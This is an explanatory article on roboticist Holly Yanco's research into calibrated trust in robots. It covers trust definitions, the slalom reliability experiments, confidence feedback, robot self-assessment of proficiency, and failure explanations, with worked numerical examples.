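# Holly Yanco on appropriate trust in robots and self-driving cars

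## Who Holly Yanco is and what appropriate trust means

Holly Yanco is an American roboticist who works in human-robot interaction (HRI), the study of how people operate robots, work beside them and understand what they are doing. Her projects have included assistive robot arms, search and rescue, exoskeletons and humanoids. Some of her work examines when a person should trust a robot with a task and when they should take it back. The aim is what researchers call appropriate trust, or calibrated trust, which is trust that matches what a system can do in a given situation.

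Yanco studied computer science and philosophy at Wellesley College and took her doctorate at MIT in 2000 with a dissertation on a robotic wheelchair whose user and computer shared control. According to AI-CARING's *Holly Yanco Named AAAS Fellow* (2024), she joined the University of Massachusetts Lowell in July 2001. She stayed for about 25 years and founded a robot test centre there, the New England Robotics Validation and Experimentation (NERVE) Center. In August 2025, UMass Amherst announced in *Riccio College of Engineering Welcomes 11 New Faculty Members* (2025) that she would start there in September. Yanco told Brian Heater of the Association for Advancing Automation, an industry body, that Amherst had asked her to help its robotics program grow (*Why This Robotics Pioneer is Sticking With Academia*, 2025). UMass Amherst also reported that the test centre is getting a second site at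 Amherst with $2 million of state money, and that Yanco directs the centre jointly with Adam Norton of Lowell.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

Much of the vocabulary comes from older work on autopilots, ships' navigation and factory control. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of this work, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. Reliance is what the person then does with the machine, such as leaving the autopilot on.

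The distinction between trusting automation and using it affects how to read almost every experiment on the subject. Lee and See borrow a chain from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often don't. An operator can trust the automation and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on. Or switching it on may take more effort than it saves. Workload and the operator's confidence in their own skill also affect the choice. So researchers can't measure trust by logging whether the person or the robot had control, and a trust questionnaire is an unreliable predictor of what people will do with the robot ten minutes later.

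In 1995, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman instead defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which is closer to an intention than an attitude. Lee and See acknowledge that this was the most widely used definition when they wrote. They object that if trust is an intention or a behaviour, its effect gets mixed up with the effects of workload and everything else that influences what people do.

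When trust is defined as an attitude, it can go wrong in two ways. Over-trust exceeds what the system can do, and under-trust falls short of it. Lee and See call the second "distrust", but *Trust Regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) uses "under-trust", which is clearer because a person can think fairly well of a robot and still underrate it. The paper lists the consequences of under-trust as needless stress and workload for the people involved, and ineffective use of the robot.

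In a 1997 paper on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley use a second pair of terms to describe behaviour, "misuse" for overreliance and "disuse" for neglect or underuse. Over-trust tends to lead to misuse and under-trust to disuse, but other factors can prevent either.

Lee and See give examples of the harm that comes from trusting automation too much or too little. Pilots who trusted their autopilot failed to take over as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators, by contrast, rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. Such disuse is easy to forget, perhaps partly because its effects are less dramatic.

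Disuse is not always the user's fault. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause, and trace many of them to designers who ignored how rare the danger was when they set the alarm's threshold. If a fault occurs once in a thousand runs, an alarm that goes off wrongly once in a hundred runs will produce about ten false alarms for every real one. People learn from that record to ignore the alarm, and then they miss the real fault.

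### Why maximal trust is the wrong target

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a robot identifies objects correctly 95% of the time in good light and 60% of the time in glare, and that each condition holds half the time. A person doing the same job is right 85% of the time in both. For each object, the person either accepts the robot's answer or identifies the object themselves.

| What the person does | Good light | Glare | Overall |
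|---|---|---|---|
| Always trusts the robot | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |
| Never trusts the robot | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Trusts it in good light only | 95% | 85% | 90% |
| Trusts it in glare only | 85% | 60% | 72.5% |

In this example, someone who ignores the robot scores 85%, and someone who trusts it completely scores 77.5%. A campaign to make people more comfortable with the robot, if it worked perfectly, would therefore lower the first person's score. Someone who switches to the robot at the right moments scores 90%. The person in the last row uses the robot just as often, but at the wrong moments, and has the lowest score of all. The score depends much more on when people use the robot than on how often they use it.

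Knowing the robot's average accuracy doesn't solve the problem. Someone who knows that the robot is right 77.5% of the time will compare that with their own 85% and sensibly never use it. Their trust is accurate for the robot as a whole, but they still lose the 5 points. Their trust lacks what Lee and See call temporal specificity, which is the degree to which trust follows moment-to-moment changes in what the automation can do. Lee and See also describe functional specificity, where trust distinguishes between a machine's functions or modes. A third term, resolution, refers to how finely trust separates levels of capability. A person with poor resolution might notice that the robot gets worse in glare but lower their trust only slightly and keep using it.

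If the person chooses correctly between themselves and the robot with probability *p*, whatever the light, the overall score is 72.5 + 17.5*p* percent. Choosing by coin flip gives 81.25%, which is worse than doing everything by hand. The person does better than working alone only when *p* is above about 71%. So a robot that gives its user vague or unreliable hints about its weak spots may be no help, in which case the user would do better to switch it off.

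In the illustration, every mistake is equally bad, which is plainly false for a car, and switching takes no effort. In practice, watching a robot and deciding whether to take over uses up attention, an effect that appears in Yanco's own experiments with robot operators.

Others in the field share this aim. Julie Shah, a roboticist at MIT, said in Robohub's *Building better trust between humans and machines* (2016) that "increasing a user's trust in the system is not the right goal". She was commenting on research with Xi Jessie Yang and Katja Hölttä-Otto. In one experiment, Yang and Hölttä-Otto had people memorise a series of images and then pick them out of a pool of similar ones, with recommendations from an automated aid. The aid's reliability varied between participants, who tended to under-trust highly reliable aids and over-trust highly unreliable ones. As they gained experience, their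 trust better matched the aid's reliability.

The participants seem to have adjusted their trust in the right direction but not far enough, at least at first, so the result doesn't fit a general claim that the public trusts machines too much or too little. Practice helped, but learning from mistakes is dangerous on a road, and someone meeting a robot for the first time has had no practice. Yang and Shah were also studying alarms that show how confident the system is and how urgent the event is, instead of only "threat" or "no threat". They expected these alarms to reduce the "cry wolf" effect, in which false alarms erode people's trust.

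### What counts as evidence of Yanco's view

Other researchers share this aim, so views on it should be credited to Yanco in particular only with care. She has not set out her position on trust in one place, and it has to be pieced together from several kinds of material, some of which are better evidence than others.

Most of Yanco's work on trust is in joint papers. The main experimental one, from 2013, has five authors: Munjal Desai, Poornima Kaniarasu, Mikhail Medvedev, Aaron Steinfeld and Yanco. An earlier workshop paper from 2009, on what robot designers could learn from automated systems, has four. These papers are the best evidence of what happened in an experiment, and they show which conclusions Yanco was willing to put her name to, but we can't tell from them who thought of an idea or whether she would put it the same way alone.

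The slides for Yanco's talk *Designing Robots for Humans* carry only her name, so they help show what she chose to emphasise. They are undated, but the latest work they cite is from September 2021, so the talk probably took place around then or later. One slide lists the results of giving robot operators feedback, with a plus sign beside "No difference in trust". This fits the idea of appropriate trust rather well, since a speaker whose goal was to raise trust would be unlikely to count that result as a gain. But the plus sign might only mean that the feedback did no harm, and the slides are fragments without the spoken part of the talk, so it would be rash to conclude much from it.

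Yanco's statements to the press are in her own words, but they are short and often about subjects other than trust. The announcement of the new test site, for instance, is good evidence about her career, but in it she talks about the strengths of the Amherst campus, opportunities for students and economic development in Massachusetts, not about trust.

The 10 December 2025 episode of the Association for Advancing Automation's podcast *Automated with Brian Heater* is a conversation with Yanco that runs for about 48 minutes. In its description, the publisher lists robot trust among the themes and promises a discussion of "capability-driven systems people can actually trust". That wording is the publisher's, though it sounds much like appropriate trust. The description is evidence that the subject came up, but it does not establish what Yanco said about it.

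### Making a robot understandable as HRI work

Yanco's clearest statement in her own words, from Heater's profile, is about understanding robots rather than trusting them. She told Heater that the things researchers do to make robots better also improve how robots interact with people. Some of those people won't be the intended users, because "there'll be bystanders to it". She counts whatever makes a robot "more understandable" as HRI.

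On Yanco's view, engineers are doing HRI throughout a robot's development, whether or not they have a user in mind, and not only when someone adds a screen and buttons at the end. Near the end of her talk, she put the same idea on two slides. The first reads "HRI = Robotics". On the second, she corrects this to "HRI = Robotics - ε", where ε (epsilon) is the usual mathematical symbol for a very small quantity. This seems to mean that nearly all of robotics is human-robot interaction, though the slides do not define the small part that isn't.

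The link from this to trust is a short inference. The person in the illustration could reach 90% only by knowing when the robot was in trouble, and people can't know that if they can't read the robot. Lee and See make a related point when they separate three kinds of information that trust can rest on: how the automation has performed, how it works, and what its designers built it for. They argue that people will tend to trust automation if they can understand how it works and it seems capable of achieving their goals in the current situation. Because of the second condition, a robot that makes its difficulty with glare obvious ought to lose its user's trust whenever the sun is in its camera. A designer who judged the robot by a trust score taken at that moment would mark down a feature that was working as intended.

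Bystanders make the problem harder. An operator can spend weeks learning how a robot behaves, as the participants in the image experiment began to do over a session. Someone who steps off a kerb in front of an automated car has no training or controls, and only a second or two to judge the car by what it does.

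## A robot that warned its operator before it failed

The operators in Yanco's main trust experiments had far more information and control than a pedestrian stepping off a kerb. They drove a real robot, saw through its camera, and could take over the steering whenever they liked. Yanco's group at Lowell and its partners at Carnegie Mellon University wanted to know whether people would take over at the right moments, and whether displaying the robot's confidence would help.

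### The slalom course

The operator had to get the robot through a slalom course of boxes. Labels on the boxes gave directions such as "turn right" or "U turn", which the operator could read on the camera feed. QR codes apparently gave the robot the same information. The robot chose the direction in autonomous mode, and the operator chose it in the other mode, a form of shared control.

The robot followed a route that the researchers had set beforehand, with wrong turns at fixed places. It wasn't reading the codes, but each wrong turn looked to the operator like a misread code. The team used four patterns of reliability, A to D. Reliability stayed the same for the whole run under A. It dropped near the start under B, in the middle under C and towards the end under D.

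*Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, by Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues, explains that the team made the workload high on purpose, so that people would need the robot's autonomy to finish in time. Yanco's slides list the operator's other jobs as avoiding collisions, positioning a camera and reporting trust along the way. Pay depended on time, collisions, wrong turns and the side tasks, so ignoring the robot cost money, as did following it down a wrong turn. This makes the choice of mode more informative than it would be if everyone were paid the same.

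### Warnings that came too late

In the 2012 version of the experiment, operators heard a message after each wrong turn giving the running total of wrong turns and the penalty. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) found that drops in reliability affected people's trust, when and how often they switched modes, and how they rated their own performance. Participants also tied their trust more strongly to their own actions than to the robot's performance. Trust scores therefore seem to partly reflect how operators judge their own driving, which is awkward if trust is supposed to follow what the machine can do.

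Kaniarasu and colleagues searched the same data again for signs of falling trust that a robot could detect without asking anyone. In runs where reliability dropped, people changed modes 400 times, and only 39 of those changes were responses to a warning. People switched most when the drop came in the middle of the run, with 181 changes, compared with 125 for early drops and 94 for late ones.

Among people who switched after a warning, those who had received more warnings before switching reported lower trust (a correlation of -0.40) but, oddly, spent more of the run in full autonomy (0.42). Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that when a system keeps failing, people can't tell its failures from their own and settle for the easier way of driving.

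A more mundane explanation is that the robot could take its scripted wrong turns only while it was choosing the direction, so people who left it in charge would hear more warnings regardless of their opinion of it. The warning count also reset to zero each time the person switched, so it grew largest for people who rarely switched. The correlations can't separate these explanations. Under either one, a designer who took heavy use of autonomy as a sign of trust would have misjudged these operators.

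### Measuring trust during the run

After the 2012 runs, people's questionnaire scores fell most when the robot had failed in the middle or near the end. Later failures may have done more damage, or people may have partly forgotten the early ones by the time they answered. We can't tell which from a questionnaire given at the end.

So Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, also collected trust reports during the run. At intervals, operators pressed a button to show whether their trust had risen or fallen. Adding up these changes gives a curve of trust over time, and the area under the curve is a single score for the whole run. Chen (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, credits Desai with this measure, the Area Under Trust Curve (AUTC).

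To illustrate what the area measures, suppose four operators each start with a trust level of 5 and report ten times. Each report raises the level by one, lowers it by one, or leaves it unchanged. If every interval has a width of one, the area for each operator is the sum of the ten levels.

| Invented operator | Trust level after each report | Level at the end | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loss | 5 5 5 5 5 5 5 5 5 5 | 5 | 50 |
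| Early loss, then recovery | 4 3 2 2 2 3 4 5 5 5 | 5 | 35 |
| Early loss, no recovery | 4 3 2 2 2 2 2 2 2 2 | 2 | 23 |
| Late loss | 5 5 5 5 5 5 5 4 3 2 | 2 | 44 |

The first two operators finish with the same level of trust. A questionnaire that captures only how they feel at the end will miss that the second trusted the robot less for most of the run. Desai and colleagues found that the usual post-run measures hid the trust people lost to early drops in reliability. They also found that trust has inertia, so it changes less readily than the robot's performance. Yanco cautiously says that early drops hurt real-time trust "differently than middle or late drops". Chen makes the stronger claim that early failures lead to dramatically lower trust than later ones.

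The area is a fair summary of how much trust there was over the run, but it depends on when trust fell as well as how far. In the table, the operator with the unrecovered early loss and the operator with the late loss both drop by three points and finish at 2, yet their areas are 23 and 44. The early failure produced a smaller area only because it left more of the run in which trust could be low. If trust has inertia, some of this will happen in any real experiment. To show that early failures shake people harder, a researcher would have to compare how far trust fell just after each failure.

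### What the confidence display changed

The 2013 experiment added confidence feedback, which showed operators how likely the robot was to be right and warned them before it made errors. Twelve people (mean age 37.4) drove without the feedback, and sixteen (mean age 22.2) drove with it. Of those sixteen, eight saw faces and eight saw what the team called non-semantic indicators, signals that, unlike faces, have no ready-made meaning.

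Yanco reports that trust did not differ when operators received the feedback. They had a better strategy for control allocation, the moment-by-moment choice of whether the person or the robot is in control, but their workload went up and they switched modes more.

The display helped people use the robot better without changing how much they trusted it. An operator can see a worried face, take over for one turn, hand control back, and truthfully report that their trust in the robot hasn't changed. The warning applies only to that turn, so it gives them little reason to revise their opinion of the robot as a whole. If anything, a robot with a working warning light deserves a slightly better opinion. Lee and See's chain from beliefs through attitudes to behaviour would suggest instead that the display should work by changing trust first.

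Because of these drawbacks, Yanco advises designers to give feedback only when the robot is failing. The operator can act on a warning. If the robot is already in charge and doing well, the operator has to glance at a smiling face but has no reason to do anything differently.

The advice seems sensible, but an operator who has taken over also needs to know when to hand control back, and the smiling face was useful for that. With failure-only feedback, the operator would have to take the end of the warning as a sign that the robot is fine, when a blank display could also mean that the display has broken. None of the groups on Yanco's slides saw warnings alone, so the advice is an inference from the drawbacks of full feedback, not the result of comparing the two designs. Yanco returned to the subject in *Feedback Methods in HRI* (Agrawal and Yanco, 2018), which examined how different kinds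 of feedback affect real-time trust and workload.

### Did the feedback keep trust high?

Wired described the work in 2014 as showing that feedback kept people's trust high. Others have described it similarly. *The role of successful human-robot interaction on trust* (2021) says that a robot's warnings before possible performance drops prevented declines in users' trust ratings. Even the researchers' own project report, on the grants website Grantome, includes the finding that status feedback "can improve trust of a robot system" while increasing workload.

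The paper and slides on the 2013 experiment differ from the project report, and they are better evidence of what that experiment found. Desai and colleagues conclude that feedback changed how people allocated control "independent of trust", and Yanco's slide reports no difference in trust. The project report covers 19 papers, so its more positive statement could rest on a different comparison, and "can improve" is a weaker claim than "kept high".

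*Robot confidence and trust alignment* (2013), which Yanco wrote with Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and another colleague, describes the ideal as real-time trust that aligns with the robot's performance, which should limit both over-trust and under-trust. The aim was to align trust with performance rather than keep it high, so a display that held trust steady through a run of wrong turns would fail.

Another finding in the Grantome report supports the same point. When the researchers reduced operators' situation awareness (their understanding of what was happening around the robot), the operators trusted the robot more. Anyone who wanted only higher trust scores could apparently get them by keeping operators less informed.

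### Small groups and perfect warnings

Finding no difference in trust between groups of 12 and 16 people is weak evidence that the feedback had no effect. Even if the display shifted trust by half a standard deviation, a respectable effect, a conventional test comparing one score per person would detect it only about a quarter of the time. The true shift would have to be about 1.1 standard deviations for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Several runs per person help somewhat, but 28 people is still a small sample, so feedback may have raised or lowered trust moderately. The comparison between faces and other indicators is even weaker evidence, with only eight people on each side.

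The age gap is the more serious problem for the positive results. The people with feedback were on average 15 years younger, and their ages varied much less. Random assignment from a single pool would rarely produce a gap that large, so the team probably recruited the groups separately. People in their early twenties may be quicker with the controls and more willing to switch modes, so the comparison can't separate the effect of age from the effect of the display.

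The warnings were also unusually good because the researchers had scripted the errors and could make every warning correct. A real robot has to predict its own failures, and it will sometimes be wrong. As in the glare example, hints that are wrong too often can leave the operator worse off than working alone. The slalom result is best read as showing how operators respond to reliable warnings.

### People who followed a robot that had erred

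In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech published an experiment suggesting that watching a robot fail may not teach people enough to replace a display. In *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust*, Schneier quotes a description of the procedure. The researchers asked 42 volunteers, most of them college students, to follow a robot marked "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. For some of them, a hidden researcher first steered the robot into the wrong room and drove it in a circle twice.

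The team then staged an emergency. The robot led people towards an exit at the back of the building and away from the doorway with clear exit signs. People generally followed it, including those who had rated it a poor guide. According to Discover's *Should Humans Trust Robots* (2016), some kept following even when it headed for a dark room blocked by furniture.

Again, what people said about the robot poorly predicted what they did with it. Yet in an earlier simulated evacuation by the same researchers, people who gave a robot low trust ratings were less likely to follow it. Trust ratings that predict choices on a screen may not predict them in a real building with an alarm sounding.

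This result calls for some caution. Nextgov's *Can You Trust a Robot?* (2016) points out that people often show poor judgment in emergencies with no robot present. The volunteers had also just followed this robot at the researchers' request, and may have assumed that nobody at a university would let it lead them into danger.

Robinette and colleagues concluded that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or "clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning", and called both options daunting. Yanco's group had tried the second. The evacuation study strengthens the case for such a signal, but it doesn't show whether frightened people would act on it.

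### The dispute over measuring trust

In the slalom, participants reported their trust as one of the side tasks, so measuring trust added to the workload that the researchers were studying. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task*, Dekarske, Bales and colleagues (2024) let participants choose when to report. Sixty-five people directed a robot arm in a simulated space station and could move a trust slider whenever they wanted. The arm ran on one of two named algorithms, one that always put objects in the right place and one that misplaced half of them.

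Participants' trust levels and whether the placement succeeded explained little about when they moved the slider; progress through the task mattered more. So even when people report a change in trust without being prompted, the change may have happened at a different time.

Sensors might make it possible to measure people's trust without asking them about it. *Using Physiological Measures, Gaze, and Facial Expressions to Model Human Trust* (2025) describes machine learning models that estimate a person's trust in a robot, and singles out a combination of pulse, skin conductance, skin temperature and gaze. But such a model must be trained on some other measure of trust, so it will reproduce that measure's faults.

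In *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, Heron and Lau (2026) object that researchers mostly ask about trust at the end of an experiment and mostly use short, scripted interactions. The slalom study avoided the first problem but not the second. In Heron and Lau's own pilot, a small talking robot helped people solve puzzles without a hidden operator controlling it. One version did little more than answer questions, while the other responded to signs of frustration with encouragement and offers of help.

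People trusted the responsive version more, but their accuracy on the tasks did not differ reliably between versions. This is nearly the reverse of the slalom result, where people made better use of the robot and their trust stayed the same. The pilot was small, dropouts disturbed the random assignment, and Heron and Lau still measured trust with a questionnaire at the end. Even so, the two experiments together make it hard to treat a trust score as a measure of how well a person and a robot work together.

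*Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring trust, reliance and capability separately and comparing them. In the planned experiment, players sort shapes on a conveyor belt and can hand any share of the work to an automated partner, which can sort 20%, 50% or 80% of the shapes in time. The game pauses every 20 shapes so players can report how much they trust the partner. The results would show, for instance, whether someone says they trust the partner but keeps the work for themselves.

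Matching trust to a robot's capability is hard because the right share of trust and work also depends on how good the person is and whether they can tell the easy cases from the hard ones. A robot with 50% capability should therefore not necessarily get 50% trust and 50% of the work. In the glare example, the robot was right 77.5% of the time, and the best user relied on it for exactly half the objects.

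## Robots that assess and explain their own competence

Unlike the scripted slalom robot, a robot in ordinary use has to work out for itself when to warn its operator. In 2018, Yanco didn't think robots could do this. In the UMass Lowell news release *Teaching robots to sort out their issues* (2018), she said that robots "can't gauge how well they are able to perform tasks", and that they couldn't report how a job was going or tell people their limits.

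Yanco introduced SUCCESS, short for Self-assessment and Understanding of Competence and Conditions to Ensure System Success. The US Department of Defense gave Carnegie Mellon, UMass Lowell, Brigham Young and Tufts $7.5 million over five years to develop robots' ability to assess their own competence and ways of measuring that ability. Lowell's share was $1.2 million, according to Aguirre (2018). The researchers planned to have a pair of Baxters, two-armed industrial robots with animated faces, assemble things, play games and search for hidden objects. They hoped to predict the robots' future performance from their track record.

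*Autonomous systems need to predict, monitor, judge their own performance* (Carnegie Mellon University, 2018) described self-assessment before, during and after a task. In the simplest form, a robot would detect whether it had finished the job satisfactorily. In the fullest form, it would explain why it could or couldn't do the job. Steinfeld, who had worked on the slalom experiments, gave the example of a self-driving car telling its passengers why it can't drop them off where they asked.

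Yanco told Aguirre that robots couldn't answer questions like "Why did you do that?" *UML Roboticists are Programming the Future* (Brennen, 2019) reports a talk in which she said a robot would instead show "a video of the last five minutes of where they got stuck". A person would have summarised the problem in a sentence.

She also hoped that the project would "increase the level of trust" between people and robots, which is in slight tension with the idea that more trust isn't the goal. The two can be reconciled, since a robot that knows when it will fail is more useful and deserves more trust than one that doesn't. Still, the quote suggests that her position may not have been fully consistent.

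### Measuring what a robot knows about itself

The project's fullest account of self-assessment is *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-robot Teams* (2022), by Norton, Admoni and nine others, including Yanco. They define a robot's proficiency by how likely it is to achieve the task and how fully, within what time, across what range of conditions, and by what standard. A robot's report of 90% confidence isn't very informative unless the user also knows the time, conditions and standard.

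The paper describes a Fetch robot, a wheeled base with one arm, collecting screws and bolts for a person building gearboxes. The robot estimates that it will probably drop a bin and tells the person, who doesn't know why and asks. The robot then has to recognise the question and give a more detailed answer. Even if the robot's estimate is correct, the person may misunderstand it. Norton and colleagues divide this process into four stages (self-assessment, communication, human understanding, and the robot's perception of the human) and collect metrics for each.

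One metric for the first stage, risk-averse reward, scores the robot on which tasks it attempts as well as how they turn out. Suppose a success earns 1 point, a failure loses 4 and declining a task scores 0, and the robot would succeed at eight of ten tasks. If it attempts all ten, it scores 8 - 8 = 0, the same as a robot that declines every task. If it declines the three tasks it is least sure of, and both failures are among them, it scores 7, even though its arm works no better than before. With these invented values, a task is worth attempting only if the chance of success is above 80%, so whoever sets the penalty also decides how cautious the robot should be.

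An accuracy vs. rejection curve doesn't require choosing a penalty. It plots the robot's success rate on the tasks it accepts against the share it refuses. If the robot would fail at the first and third of the three doubtful tasks but succeed at the second, its success rate would be 80% with no refusals, 89% with one, 87.5% with two and 100% with three. A robot that refused tasks at random would average about 80% regardless of how many it refused, so a flat curve means that the robot's confidence doesn't predict whether it will succeed. Even when the curve is good, somebody else has to do the refused tasks.

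Forecasting time is the gap between the prediction of a failure and the failure itself. The messages in the 2012 slalom would have had a negative forecasting time, because they came after each wrong turn. A robot that waits for more evidence can be surer of its warning, but it leaves the person less time to act.

Projection clarity measures how easily someone can predict what will happen from what the robot has told them. Norton and colleagues cite a study that measured it by counting people whose confidence in their predictions was above neutral. They note that the predictions don't have to be right. If a robot wrongly says it can lift a bin, and everyone confidently expects it to, its projection clarity is high. A separate metric, expectations, covers whether people predict correctly, so a designer who reported only projection clarity could present over-trust as good communication.

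Norton and colleagues call their collection of metrics a starting point and acknowledge that researchers haven't robustly validated some of them. The collection also assumes that the person involved gave the robot its task, so it leaves out bystanders.

### What people want a robot to explain

In *The Need for Verbal Robot Explanations*, Han, Phillips and Yanco (2021) examined whether people want robots to explain themselves. They showed 366 people a video of a robot that had been told to hand over a cup. The cup was slightly out of reach, but nobody told the viewers that. Depending on the version, the robot did nothing, turned its head towards the cup, or turned its head and repeatedly moved its arm towards the cup. Each of these came with and without a headshake, making six versions.

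The gestures were meant to show that the robot couldn't reach, but Han and Yanco (2020) report in *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* that viewers took the headshake for disobedience and found the arm movement unclear. In all six versions, participants agreed that the robot should explain itself. They wanted a short summary at the time, given the way a person would give it, with answers to a few follow-up questions. The team repeated the study 15 months later with another 366 people, and the main conclusions held.

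Han and Yanco also sorted people's written reasons for wanting an explanation. (They count 372 valid participants in the first study, not 366.) The most common reason, given by 26.3%, was that the failure didn't meet their expectations. Another 22% wanted to confirm that the robot could do the task, would do it, or would do it correctly, which is close to what SUCCESS set out to build. About 14% wanted to understand the robot better, and 11.6% wanted to fix it or have someone else fix it. A probability of failure wouldn't have helped the people who wanted it fixed very much.

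Someone watching a short video can easily agree that a robot should explain itself, but somebody who worked beside it all day might be less keen. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), from a different group, found that people in its kitchen-cleaning scenarios wanted explanations more when the robot's behaviour surprised them. They preferred short explanations that gave the robot's intention and the relevant circumstances. This fits Yanco's advice from the slalom to give feedback only when the robot is failing.

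The use of video is another limitation, though perhaps a smaller one. In *Human Perception of Robot Failure and Explanation During a Pick-and-Place Task*, Ngo, Carter and Steinfeld (2024) tested four kinds of explanation in person with 24 people. Participants found speech more humanlike than gestures or visual cues, and the results were consistent with those of the earlier online study.

### Explaining failures before they happen

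Yanco's group then compared explanations given before and after a failure. LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive or Proactive?*, showed 186 people three videos each of a Fetch robot moving a screw from a bin to a caddy, a tray for gearbox parts. Something went wrong in every video: the bin was empty, the experimenter moved it while the robot was looking for a screw, or the caddy was too far away.

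The robot ran on a behaviour tree, a branching plan that breaks a goal into smaller steps. In the baseline version, it announced only that it could not complete its task. The reactive version waited for a step to fail and then named it, for instance saying that it could not pick the screw because it could not detect it. For the proactive version, the team added "assumption checkers" to the tree, which monitor conditions the plan depends on, such as whether the camera image is up to date. When a condition didn't hold, the robot named the problem and said which part of the job it would not be able to do, before trying an action that would probably fail.

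After each video, participants chose the cause of the failure from a list. The table shows how many chose correctly.

| What went wrong | Baseline | Reactive | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screw bin was empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Someone moved the screw bin | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Caddy was out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

People also trusted the proactive robot most, rating it 4.47 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.08 for the reactive version and 3.66 for the baseline. When asked which they preferred, 127 people chose the proactive explanation, 49 the reactive one and 7 the baseline.

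The diagnosis results are the most useful, because a person who knows that the caddy is out of reach can push it closer, while someone who thinks the robot can't see it may waste time on the camera. But the proactive explanations were both earlier and more informative, so the experiment can't separate the value of speaking early from the value of knowing the cause. The reactive robot said which action had failed but not why, while the proactive robot more or less gave the answer to the multiple-choice question. A robot that failed first and then named the real cause might have done just as well on that question.

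The trust scores are harder to interpret. The robot failed in every video, so the proactive version got no more screws into the caddy than the others. It did notice problems sooner, which warrants some extra trust. Whether it warrants 0.8 points is unclear, since nobody in the study had to rely on the robot. LeMasurier, Yanco and their colleagues recommend proactive systems as a way to increase adoption. That may be a reasonable aim for a factory, but it isn't the same as appropriate trust.

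Participants' confidence illustrates the problem with projection clarity. People apparently need little explanation to feel that they know what happened. After the baseline message, participants rated their confidence in their diagnosis at 5.21 out of 7 on average, although most were wrong about two of the three failures.

The robot built its explanations by inserting the names of steps into templates, and one participant asked for better grammar. The computer science bibliography dblp lists a 2024 paper by Tagliamonte, Yanco and two colleagues on explaining failures with behaviour trees and large language models. A language model should fix the grammar, but it could also make a wrong diagnosis sound more convincing.

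### When the warnings are sometimes wrong

In the proactive videos, the robot always warned of a real problem, so viewers never saw a false alarm or a failure that the checkers had missed, both of which a robot will produce in ordinary use.

Suppose a robot makes 100 turns and fails at 10 of them. It warns before 8 of the failures and before 5% of the 90 good turns, which adds 4.5 false alarms on average. Since 8 of the 12.5 warnings are correct, the chance of failure after a warning is 64%. The robot gives no warning before the other 87.5 turns and fails at 2 of them, a 2.3% chance of failure.

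An operator who assumes the robot will succeed whenever it gives no warning trusts it too much. This mistake is easy to make because the robot completes about 43 turns without a warning for each one it fails without a warning, and by the time it fails, the operator may have stopped watching. Some operators may make the opposite mistake and ignore the warnings because more than a third are false, even though the robot is still about 28 times as likely to fail after a warning as it is without one.

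Suppose the operator fails at 4% of turns when driving by hand. If they take over at every warning and otherwise leave the robot alone, the pair will fail 2.5 times in 100 turns, compared with 4 for the operator alone and 10 for the robot alone. So imperfect warnings can be well worth having, but the result depends on how often the robot fails. In the next table, the warning system still catches 80% of failures and gives false alarms on 5% of good turns, and only the difficulty of the course for the robot changes.

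| Robot's failures per 100 turns | Chance of failure after a warning | Chance of failure after silence | Failures if the operator takes over at each warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 0.2% | 0.4 |
| 10 | 64% | 2.3% | 2.5 |
| 30 | 87% | 8.3% | 7.1 |

On the hardest course, the robot's warnings come true more often than on the other courses, but the operator would do better to drive the whole way themselves. The robot fails at 8.3% of the turns where it gives no warning, about twice the operator's own rate. An operator who judged the robot by how often its warnings came true would trust it most on this course, where it is the least useful.

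A robot could help by giving a probability of failure instead of a warning or silence, but the probability would need both calibration and discriminability. Calibration means that when the robot reports a 30% chance of failure, it fails 30% of the time. Discriminability means that it gives higher probabilities to the turns that go wrong. In the first example, a robot that reported a 10% chance of failure before every turn would be perfectly calibrated but useless, because it wouldn't show which turns were more likely to go wrong. In *Improving Robot Proficiency Self Assessment via Meta Assessment*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, two of whom were on the SUCCESS team, trained a second model to correct a robot's first estimate of its own proficiency. In a simulated navigation task and a task with a real robot arm, the corrected estimates matched standard methods on calibration and had very good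 discriminability, even when the first estimate's discriminability was much worse.

Some evidence suggests that people benefit from such estimates. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022) found that people who received the robot's assessment before a task had fewer task failures and trusted the robot slightly more. The tasks were short and simple. The paper warns that in longer ones, an assessment made beforehand can quickly become outdated and lead people to push the robot past its limits. For example, an operator who learned the 2.3% figure on the easier course would have an outdated estimate after driving onto the hard one.

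### Why someone else has to test the robot

The 64% and 2.3% figures exist only because somebody counted the failures, including those the robot didn't predict. The robot can't be relied on to count them itself, because dirt on the camera that makes it misjudge a turn may also make it misjudge its confidence. Norton and colleagues also list truthfulness as one way a robot's messages can vary. Their example is a robot that reports no problems when it has small ones that are unlikely to affect its performance.

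Estimating the rate of silent failures takes many trials. A tester who saw 2 failures in 88 silent turns could say only that the true rate was probably between 0.3% and 8%. The operator could reasonably look away for a while if the rate were 0.3%, but should be driving if it were 8%.

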